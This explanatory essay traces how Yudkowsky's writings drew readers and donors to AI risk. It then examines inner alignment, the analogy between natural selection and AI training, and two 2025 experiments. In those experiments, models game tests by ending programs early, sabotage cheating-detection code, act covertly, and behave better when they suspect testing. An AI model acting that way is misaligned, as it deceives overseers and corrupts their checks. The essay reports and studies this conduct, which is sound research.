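The Oxford participants thought an engineered pandemic was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but less than half as likely to kill everyone. LessWrong's question asked about a death toll between those two. Many readers who chose a pandemic may therefore have accepted Yudkowsky's argument about AI, and some probably expected superintelligence only after 2100. The surveys are still evidence against the idea that reading the posts made people rank AI above every other danger. They don't show whether the posts made people more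 worried about AI, because respondents didn't report what they had believed before reading them.

### How donors found the institute

For *2013 in Review* (2014), MIRI, which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across the institute. Of about 35 who replied, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong. Four named *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the novel-length fan fiction he began publishing online in 2010. About ten had found the institute some other way.

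Roughly 60 per cent of these donors came through the posts, but most of the money came from three people. Jed McCaleb, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn gave $875,000 between them, while all other individuals and their employers' matching schemes gave $690,000. Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype, has said that Yudkowsky's essays led him to the subject of AI risk.

The survey also leaves out readers of the posts who did not donate. Donors told the institute where they first encountered it, but something else may have persuaded them later. About half said they were excited about its new technical research.

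MIRI found it very difficult to win donors who had not already spent a long time with ideas about rationality, effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good) or the risk of extinction. It therefore planned to send most new contacts to those communities first and ask for money later. In the same year it reduced its general outreach and reported that some indirect outreach seemed cost-effective. These decisions fit Yudkowsky's earlier belief that people need long preparation before they will support work on AI. They also fit a less flattering explanation, that the case for AI risk convinces mainly people who have spent months among others who accept it.

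In MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), an anonymous donor describes this experience. He read about AI risk on LessWrong and came to think it more urgent than the problems he had cared about before. He began to trust MIRI because of its response to Holden Karnofsky's critique of the organization. Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI as a tool that gives advice rather than an agent that acts. The donor thought some of Karnofsky's objections were plainly mistaken, then found that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky rejected them for reasons like his own. He saw the same agreement in many smaller discussions.

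He had learned about the subject through Yudkowsky's writing, so he expected to be biased towards Yudkowsky's view, and he worried that he was dismissing clever people so quickly. He spent four months checking his reasons. He came to respect the other side more, but his conclusions stayed the same, and a campaign that matched donations finally prompted him to give.

He deserves credit for his caution, but the agreement that reassured him is weak evidence. Someone who learns a subject from one writer tends to answer critics as that writer does, whether or not that writer is right. MIRI also chose to publish this story because it ended in a donation.

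Other readers read much of the same material and weren't convinced. In 2010, *Other Existential Risks* set out what its author took to be the institute's main claims in order to question them. One was that giving to the institute was the most cost-effective way to reduce the risk of human extinction. Another LessWrong reader said in a similar discussion that he wouldn't read all of Yudkowsky's work, because he had already read so much of it without being convinced and could do more about such risks in other ways. Hanson also still disagreed after reading everything up to January 2009.

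### From reading to working on AI

Carl Shulman, who later did research for the institute and then at Oxford, was listed as a contributor on one of the earliest saved copies of Overcoming Bias. The evolution posts came a year later, so they can't have drawn him to the blog. In March 2009 he warned that students may revere teachers simply because they deal with them only on subjects the students know less about.

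Luke Muehlhauser described in "My Own Story", a chapter he published online in 2011, how he grew up as a pastor's son, lost his faith and wrote a blog about atheism. He then came across the 1965 paragraph in which I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an intelligence explosion. The argument struck him hard because it seemed to follow from things he already believed. He joined the Singularity Institute in 2011 and was running it within months.

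Nate Soares, who took over from Muehlhauser in 2015, had been looking for a way to save the world since he was a teenager. In "On saving the world" (2014), he wrote that he had first planned to do it by redesigning political and economic institutions. After he found LessWrong, he decided that AI was more urgent.

Muehlhauser and Soares both changed their minds about something specific, and both had habits that made the change easier. Muehlhauser had already left his religion because of an argument, and Soares had already given himself an enormous task. Neither seems to have needed a friend at the institute to become concerned, although both later joined it. All of these men stayed and did well there, so we can't tell from their stories how often people with the same background read the same posts and lost interest.

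### Persuasion, prior sympathy or social ties

Critics noticed early that Yudkowsky discussed bias before danger. At a 2009 conference he gave a talk called "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks", which began with common errors of reasoning. The New Atlantis (2009) complained that he was telling people how stupid they are, and called one of his examples ridiculous. The example concerned people's tendency to find a detailed story more plausible than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less probable. The magazine objected that plausible doesn't mean probable. That objection doesn't apply to the best-known experiments, in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked directly which of two statements was more probable.

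A mathematician who interviewed Yudkowsky in 2011 worried that people with different visions of the future do most of their serious thinking among those who agree with them, and so grow more confident than an outsider would think reasonable. He had environmentalists in mind as well as believers in the singularity.

In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues criticized the AI safety community itself, arguing that web forums, career advice and prize competitions hold it together and that its ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. This describes the institute's practice from 2009 fairly well, since it recruited fellows on a site it helped to run and looked for donors among the same readers. Their argument doesn't show that the community is wrong about AI risk, because most research fields also train newcomers,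 give prizes and hire people who already share their assumptions.

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres put more weight on what people already believed. They grouped rationalism with related movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, and traced them all back to eugenics. These movements certainly shared members, and Yudkowsky recruited some of LessWrong's first users from SL4, a transhumanist list. But in 2023 James Hughes and Eli Sennesh compared an earlier version of the argument to a conspiracy theory, because it treats people who disagree about politics, religion and technology as a single movement. The history of eugenics also does little to explain why a former evangelical or an economics student found a particular post convincing.

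Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, offered another explanation in a 2025 *Asterisk* article on why several small, damaging groups had formed among rationalists. Brennan suggested that the Sequences implicitly promise to teach readers to think better and to give them a place among the few people who will shape the future. That promise would appeal most to people who already wanted such a role, as Soares did, and it could keep them reading whether or not the argument about AI was sound.

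The three explanations fit different stages of a reader's path. Earlier sympathies best explain who started reading and who stayed, since many people said they had been rationalists since childhood and MIRI found it hard to raise money elsewhere. They don't explain why people who had meant to work on something else chose AI. Muehlhauser, Soares and the donor each reported that change and connected it with an argument he had read. Social ties probably did most to turn belief into a career, because the institute offered readers a house, colleagues and eventually salaries.

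People outside the network also came to worry about AI. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. He said the abilities of recent language models had changed his mind about how soon machines might become smarter than people. He reached a similar conclusion without the blog's long preparation, although he had working systems to look at.

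In 2007 there were no such systems, so Yudkowsky had to rely on readers' willingness to follow an argument. By about 2013, according to Deku-shrub, MIRI had enough supporters for him to leave community-building and return to research. Many of LessWrong's other main writers stopped posting there around the same time, partly because so many community members now lived near one another in the San Francisco Bay Area.

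## The posts reread as a warning about trained AI

The language models that alarmed Hinton got their abilities from training. A computer adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the output scores well, and nobody writes down a goal for it. In 2007 Yudkowsky was mainly warning about a different method, in which a programmer chooses a simple goal and installs it by hand. But he also wrote in his posts on evolution that natural selection has only one criterion, yet the minds it produced don't care about it. Later writers applied this idea to training.

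The two warnings concern different mistakes. The first is to give an AI a goal that leaves out something important. The second can happen even if the designer trains it on exactly the right goal, because the machine may perform well while pursuing a different one. Similarly, a school that gives prizes for reading may choose bad books, but even if it chooses good ones, its pupils may end up caring only about the prizes.

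### Muir's hens

In *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (19 November 2007), Yudkowsky considered what happens when people use selection as a tool. He took his main example from a blog that had compared hen breeding with the collapse of the energy company Enron. Breeders used to breed from the hens that laid the most eggs and the cockerels whose daughters laid the most. But a hen can lay more eggs than her neighbours partly by pecking them into submission, and her daughters may inherit the habit. Hens bred this way pecked each other to death unless they had clipped beaks or separate cages.

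Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, give the arithmetic behind this. In a group of *n* animals, the total effect of an animal's genes on the group's output is

*D* + (*n* − 1) × *S*

where *D* is the effect on the animal itself and *S* is the effect on each companion. Suppose a gene for aggression adds ten eggs a year to a hen's own output and costs each of her cage-mates two. In a cage of nine, the total effect is 10 − 8 × 2 = −6 eggs. A breeder who compares individual hens sees the ten extra eggs and spreads the gene, while a breeder who compares whole cages sees the loss and removes it.

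*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, by the geneticist William Muir, describes an experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorns. Muir housed the daughters of each cockerel together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Between the second and sixth generations, yearly deaths fell from 68 per cent to 8.8 per cent, which was about the rate among unselected hens that lived alone. Average survival over the year rose from 169 to 348 days, and the number of eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. Longer lives accounted for 90 of the 146 extra eggs, because a hen laying at the earlier rate of 0.52 eggs a day would have produced 181 in 348 days. The rest came from a rise in the daily rate to 0.68.

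Muir's experiment had no line bred from the best individual layers, so it couldn't show that the usual method had made hens violent. A companion paper, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir 1996), compared the group-selected hens with unselected hens of the same ancestry and with a commercial strain, all with intact beaks. Yudkowsky quoted death rates at 58 weeks of 20 per cent for the group-selected hens, 54 per cent for the unselected hens and 89 per cent for the commercial hens. The commercial hens did worse than the unselected ones, as expected if the usual method makes hens violent, although they also had different ancestors.

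Muir later ran a more direct test on quail in groups of 16. According to Ellen and colleagues, when he chose parents by the effect of their genes on their own weight, the birds got no heavier and more of them died. When he also counted the effect on their companions, the birds got heavier.

The method worked less well in ordinary commercial breeding. Ellen and colleagues bred hens for six generations to reduce cannibalism, choosing birds by their relatives' survival. Hens from the selected line outlived unselected hens by 13 days in the first generation and 19 in the sixth, but died 12 days sooner in the fifth. One of Yudkowsky's readers also doubted that hens were typical. He wrote that breeders of cows, apples and wheat generally ignore effects on neighbours, and yields still go up every year.

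The hen breeders chose a bad criterion, because they measured each bird's egg production and ignored the harm she did to the others. Enron made a similar mistake when it fired the lowest-ranked tenth of its staff every year and paid huge bonuses to the highest-ranked. Another reader asked what evolution had to do with this, since bad incentives seemed to explain it well enough. The question was fair, because Yudkowsky had argued two days earlier that companies hardly evolve. Enron's traders changed mostly by learning what was rewarded, which is more like training an AI than breeding hens.

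The post mentions AI mainly to dismiss simulated evolution as a way of building it. Yudkowsky thought such programs could solve small design problems but not larger ones, and he was glad of it. Natural selection had produced brains, and he wrote that he would drop everything else to stop a process that was as powerful and amoral but didn't need millions of years. An evolutionary biologist replied that he was exaggerating how slow evolution is, since single-celled organisms under strong selection in the laboratory can quickly evolve simple multicellular forms. Neither of them discussed what a mind bred by people might want.

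### How far Yudkowsky took the second lesson

*Thou Art Godshatter*, from the previous week, clearly describes the second mistake in the case of humans. Yudkowsky wrote that selection's criterion "did not successfully quine". A quine is a program that prints its own code, so he meant that the criterion had failed to copy itself into the minds it produced.

But he blamed this on the stupidity of natural selection and the limits of early brains. In his view, a human engineer who had just built a creature capable of planning would have told it the goal directly and removed the old reward system. Read this way, the story reassures anyone who builds an AI deliberately, because only a mindless designer would make the mistake it describes.

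Yudkowsky had already noticed a similar danger in trained AIs. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, his 2004 proposal for what a Friendly AI should aim at, he wrote that an AI trained to make humans smile might acquire a goal that tiny smiley faces would satisfy. He also said that building a Friendly AI would be harder than wiping out humanity, because someone could do the latter by trying out AI designs until a few worked, without necessarily understanding why, or by using a method such as directed evolution that doesn't hold the AI to a fixed target.

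Wei Dai, who later tested Yudkowsky's speed limit for evolution, had made the comparison with genes even earlier. *My 2003 post on the evolutionary argument for AI* reprints a message he sent to the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003. He asked why people aren't faithful servants of their genes, and whether the builders of a friendly intelligence could learn anything from the genes' "catastrophe". His explanation was that harmful ideas were evolving too fast for people's genetic defences against them.

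Yudkowsky's fullest discussion of training from this period is *Magical Categories*, from August 2008, which makes the argument without appealing to evolution. It retells a story, possibly untrue, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network correctly sorted photographs it had never seen, but it failed when the army tried it. All the photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all those of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

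Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's plan to teach machines to recognise happiness could fail in the same way. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. A concept such as "smile" divides these images by whether they count as examples of it, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. A vast number of them fit any realistic set of examples, and only some of those include tiny models of smiling faces. Hibbard had objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky was confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework for AI, with one simple kind of network.

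Like Yudkowsky's count of possible minds, the number of wrong concepts can't be used to predict which concept training will find. Image recognition later became very accurate on new photographs, although there were as many wrong concepts as before. Yudkowsky's point about unfamiliar cases is stronger. If the examples contain nothing like a microscopic sculpture of a face, they can't determine whether such a sculpture counts as a smile.

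He added that even a perfect concept of a smile wouldn't make Hibbard's AI safe. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could force their faces into permanent smiles. In this case the AI has exactly the goal its designers gave it, so the fault is in the goal itself.

By 2008, Yudkowsky had argued that natural selection favored genetic fitness without making it the goal of human minds, and separately that a trained AI might learn the wrong goal. None of these posts uses the first claim as evidence for the second. He still hoped to write a Friendly AI whose goals its programmers understood, and that AI would have had this problem only if they made it by trial and error.

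### Inner alignment

Others connected the two ideas over the next decade. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces the discussion through an article from about 2016 on Arbital, a site Yudkowsky helped create, and two February 2017 posts by Jessica Taylor, who was then at MIRI. A "daemon" was an optimiser that arose from strong optimisation of something else. Humans were the standard example, since natural selection had produced them and they pursued goals of their own.

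In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues replaced this term because it made the thing sound human, and they stated the problem more exactly. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well by some standard represented inside it. A bottle cap holds water in, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching.

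A training process is an optimiser because it searches for parameters that score well. Sometimes it might produce a model that is also an optimiser, for example one that searches by comparing plans. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word they use to mean "below". The standard the model uses in its search can differ from the one used in training. *Inner alignment* is the problem of getting the two to match. *Outer alignment* is the problem of getting the training standard to match what people want.

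They express the relationship between the two searches like this:

θ* = argmax<sub>θ</sub> E[*O*<sub>base</sub>(π<sub>θ</sub>)]

π<sub>θ</sub> = argmax<sub>π</sub> E[*O*<sub>mesa</sub>(π | θ)]

"Argmax" means the option with the highest value, and E is an average over situations. In the first line, training picks the parameters θ whose behaviour, π<sub>θ</sub>, scores highest on the training standard, *O*<sub>base</sub>. In the second, the model picks its behaviour by its own standard, *O*<sub>mesa</sub>. The training standard doesn't appear in the second line. It affects the model's standard only through the parameters, which training scores by the behaviour they produce.

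Suppose developers train a model to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. A model that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will score equally well. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second model will navigate skilfully to the furniture.

Hubinger and colleagues then used evolution to illustrate the distinction. Selection was the outer process, human brains were the optimisers it produced, and a decision not to have children was a possible example of the mismatch. They called this an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a mismatch can exist, but warned in a footnote that they didn't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

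They also suggested why training might favour stand-ins for its goal, with much the same reasoning Yudkowsky had used for the squirrel. A child who cared only about spreading genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces the chance of having children twenty years later, but one who dislikes pain can skip this calculation. In a complicated environment, a model that wants useful things directly may likewise perform better than one that has to work out how they connect to the training goal.

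They pointed to one way the comparison may mislead. Early humans had no way to learn about genetic fitness, so they could have aimed at it only if knowledge of it had been encoded in their genome. A modern language model is in a better position because its training text includes a great deal about what its developers want.

### The comparison in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky later relied more heavily on the comparison. In "AGI Ruin", his June 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he argued that training an AI on even a very exact and simple goal doesn't put that goal inside the AI. He cited humans and genetic fitness as the only case we know of.

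In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes this argument in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". One of their examples is the taste for sugar, which led our ancestors to energy-rich food. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. An observer who knew that selection rewarded our ancestors for getting energy would hardly have predicted this. They expect a superintelligence to have similarly unpredictable preferences, and think it could satisfy them better without us.

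The book uses much the same biology as the 2007 posts but describes human engineers differently. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, an engineer could have avoided the failure of natural selection by stating the goal directly. In the book, developers grow an AI by training it and don't understand the resulting numbers, so they have no place to write a goal. The comparison between evolution and AI became more relevant because developers gave up the kind of design that Yudkowsky had once contrasted with evolution.

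The sucralose example shows at most that an AI's aims may differ from its training goal. A person who drinks diet cola also departs from natural selection's criterion, without harming anyone else. To argue that odd preferences would lead to human extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that an AI would be powerful enough to ignore us and that its preferences would leave us out. To show the second, they need something like the argument in *Value is Fragile*, which the example doesn't provide.

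### Whether training resembles selection

Selection can change a brain only by changing the genome. The genome holds 750 megabytes, or about six billion bits, and a brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, roughly 17,000 for each bit. Genes therefore can't specify most of what an adult knows or wants.

Training has no such bottleneck. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, then adjusts all the parameters together. Quintin Pope, who helped develop the shard theory of human values, has argued that this and other differences make human evolution a poor guide to AI. Developers also choose the training data, and they can stop to examine a model and train it again.

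The main reply is that gradient descent still responds only to the model's output. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a place where the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, which lights it ten seconds later. If training rewards light, a model that wants light and a model that wants to press buttons will both press the button as often as they can. They get the same score, so the score doesn't favor either model, however precisely training can adjust them.

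Developers who think of this problem can disconnect the button or add a second switch, and the two models will then behave differently. Natural selection includes no tests designed to find out what an animal wants. Developers can therefore rule out many wrong aims, although direct adjustment doesn't guarantee the right one. How many wrong aims they miss will depend on how varied their tests are and which aims a network learns most easily, and human evolution provides little evidence about either.

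### A lifetime as the better comparison

In July 2022, Alexander Turner and Pope argued in "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment" that researchers should look at how individual people acquire values. On this view, natural selection resembles a designer choosing a learning method and a reward system, and training an AI resembles a brain's development from birth to adulthood. Every adult who cares about friends or family is then an example of a learning process that produced values, whereas human evolution is a single case.

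Pope applied this to ice cream in March 2023, in "My Objections to 'We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky'". Our ancestors never tasted ice cream, so they never learned to want it. Modern people eat it, find it rewarding and want more. In machine learning terms, modern people have different training data from their ancestors, so what they learn isn't surprising. Pope thought the lesson for developers was the ordinary one that they shouldn't reward an AI for doing things they don't want.

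He was right that the taste for ice cream is a poor example of learned goals going wrong in a new setting. But his lesson is hard to follow, because developers can't recognise every action they don't want. The rewards natural selection gave people worked well enough until people learned to produce sweetness without the energy. Similarly, a capable AI may find ways its developers haven't imagined to earn a high score.

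People don't reliably come to want whatever rewarded their learning, either. Many would refuse a device that gave them constant pleasure, although pleasure has guided their learning since birth. Someone may avoid trying heroin because they expect never to want it. If a person's learning is the right comparison for AI training, it suggests that an AI might not aim at whatever its training rewarded. This could be good or bad. People come to love particular children and friends, which no simple reward describes, but parents who want a child to share their religion or politics often fail. Unlike a language model, a child also inherits a brain that selection adapted to human company.

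*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* combines both comparisons. A slow outer process with a crude but real test, such as death or bankruptcy, trains and restrains a faster inner process that can be misled. Selection does this to learning animals, and competition does it to companies. Selection still acts on people, too. Those who strongly want children will tend to have more of them, and if the desire is partly inherited, it should become more common. But this takes many generations, while contraception spread within a lifetime. Developers can retrain a model much faster than selection can change a species, if they notice the fault and the model cannot yet stop them.

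### Whether people have abandoned fitness

Another objection is that the supposed failure never happened. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell argued in an October 2023 essay, "Evolution Solved Alignment", that humans are an enormous success when judged by reproduction. There are about eight billion of us, compared with a few million before farming. Most people still have children and look after them, and noble families spent centuries arranging marriages to continue their lines.

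Soares had already answered a version of this in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* by separating two claims. The first, which he hoped nobody would dispute, is that people don't literally try to maximise genetic fitness and regularly give up some of it for other things. The second, which he thought was more open to argument, is that if an AI valued goodness only as much as people value fitness, the future wouldn't be particularly good.

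The size of the population doesn't refute the first claim. Selection favours more copies however many already exist, and a large population may show only that people have become good at getting food and curing disease. If people wanted descendants above all, they would probably have more as they got richer, but birth rates have usually fallen. In South Korea, a rich country with excellent medicine, women were having fewer than 0.8 children each on average in 2024.

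Love for children matters more to the second claim. It shows that selection can give a mind a strong concern for something close to what selection favors, and adoption shows that this concern can survive without the genetic benefit. An AI that cared about people as parents care about their children might be safe to live with. But selection connected parental love with the survival of actual children over many generations, while an AI could score highly for giving good help without caring about anyone. The human case therefore gives some hope that part of a training goal will survive, but developers can't use it to predict which part.

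### Two experiments from 2025

Experiments on AI models can test this without relying on biology. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, described an experiment in which a language model learned to cheat on programming tasks. They gave it information about ways to get full marks without doing the work, such as ending a program early so that the tests appear to have passed. They then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where these tricks worked.

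The model learned to cheat, and it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with users who had bad intentions. When asked to help with research on detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the code in about 12 per cent of trials. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks.

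When the training instructions were reworded to say that cheating was acceptable for these tasks, the model cheated as much as before, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. One explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be bad in other ways, and that cheating with permission no longer implies anything about the model's character.

This result supports both sides of the dispute. The reward and the cheating were the same in both versions, yet the models turned out differently, so the reward alone didn't determine what they learned, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But the researchers changed the result by explaining the situation to the model, and natural selection has no counterpart to that explanation. The experiment also began with a faulty reward, so it doesn't show what a perfect one would produce.

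In the other experiment, good behaviour extended beyond the situations used in training. In September 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported training two OpenAI models to consult a set of rules before acting. The rules prohibited covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. In tests across many situations unlike those in training, covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of trials for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

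The trained models also remarked more often that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that a model is less likely to act covertly when it believes this. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes that nobody is checking. A few serious failures remained.

The first experiment fits the comparison with evolution better, because the reward led to behaviour that nobody had selected for. The second is evidence that developers can sometimes teach a rule that holds in new situations. Both teams judged the models by what they did and wrote, whereas Hubinger and colleagues defined inner alignment in terms of a search inside the model and the standard guiding it. A model might weaken code because it has a lasting aim, or because it is imitating the sort of character who would. Human beings have lasting aims, but neither experiment established whether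 these models did.
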